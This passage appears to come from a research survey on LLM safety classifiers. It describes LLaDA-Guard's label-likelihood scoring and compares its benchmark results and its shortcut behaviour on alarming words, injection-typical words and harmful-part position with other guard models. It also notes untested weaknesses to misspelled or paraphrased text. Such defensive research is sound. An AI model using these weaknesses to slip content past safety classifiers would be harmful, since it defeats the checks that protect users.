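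### Scoring how well each label explains the text

Ordinary training rewards a guard model only for getting the verdict right, so a few giveaway words may be enough. Training a classifier to write a reason as well gives it more to learn from each example. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, go further and make the model account for the whole text. Their classifier, LLaDA-Guard, computes

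s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and labels the text unsafe if s is above 0. If the text is e² (about 7.4) times as likely under the unsafe label, s is 2, which corresponds to an 88% chance that it is unsafe when both labels are equally common.

LLaDA-Guard is based on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. To estimate s, it hides about 15% of the tokens and measures how well the model predicts them when the label is "unsafe" and when it is "safe". It does this with three different sets of hidden tokens. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard with LoRA on 40,000 examples. One part of the loss rewards the correct label, and the other rewards predicting the text well under that label.

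On six safety tests, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9, about the same as WildGuard (84.8) and slightly above Qwen3Guard 8B (82.8). The researchers also ran several tests for reliance on shortcuts:

- **Harmless prompts with alarming words.** LLaDA-Guard labelled 87.9% correctly, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard and 80.2% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Llama Guard 3 did better still, at 94.8%.
- **Words typical of prompt injections.** It raised no false alarms on harmless prompts with one, two or three such words. Granite Guardian's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% as the number of words increased.
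- **Position of the harmful part.** Its F1 stayed close to its best value wherever the harmful part appeared in a long prompt. Several other guard models did much worse when it came early.
- **Influence of the prompt on the verdict about a reply.** The researchers attached the same safe replies to safe and then to unsafe prompts. The share that LLaDA-Guard labelled unsafe rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and replies, hardly changed.

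These results suggest that LLaDA-Guard relies less on single words than the most accurate of the other guard models. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the training objective, because the models also differ in their base models and training data. Lek and colleagues tried to isolate the objective by having LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict word directly, which lowered its average F1 by about 4 points. But they reused weights trained for the other way of scoring. A fairer test would train a second copy of LLaDA to predict the verdict.

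LLaDA-Guard was not tested on misspelled or paraphrased text. Its scoring method may help with typos because a typo makes a text less likely under both labels, and an equal drop cancels out of s. However, a misspelled word may provide less evidence for either label, and LLaDA-Guard could still learn to treat typos as a sign of harm if they were more common in its unsafe training examples. The scoring also takes six passes through the network instead of one.

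No study of these methods has tested a safety classifier on perturbed text and compared it with its base model.

| Method | Tested on safety classifiers | Tested on perturbed text | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring paraphrases alike | Yes | Yes, paraphrases | Only with the released guard model |
| Averaging with the original weights | No, images | No, unfamiliar images | Yes |
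| RIFT | No, film reviews and sentence pairs | Yes, synonym attacks | No |
| ROSE | No, four language tasks | Yes, various attacks | No |
| Segment comparison with a LoRA penalty | No, summaries | Yes, typos, synonyms and paraphrases | No |
| Protecting a guard model's activations | Yes | No | Only with the released guard model |
| LLaDA-Guard | Yes | No | No |
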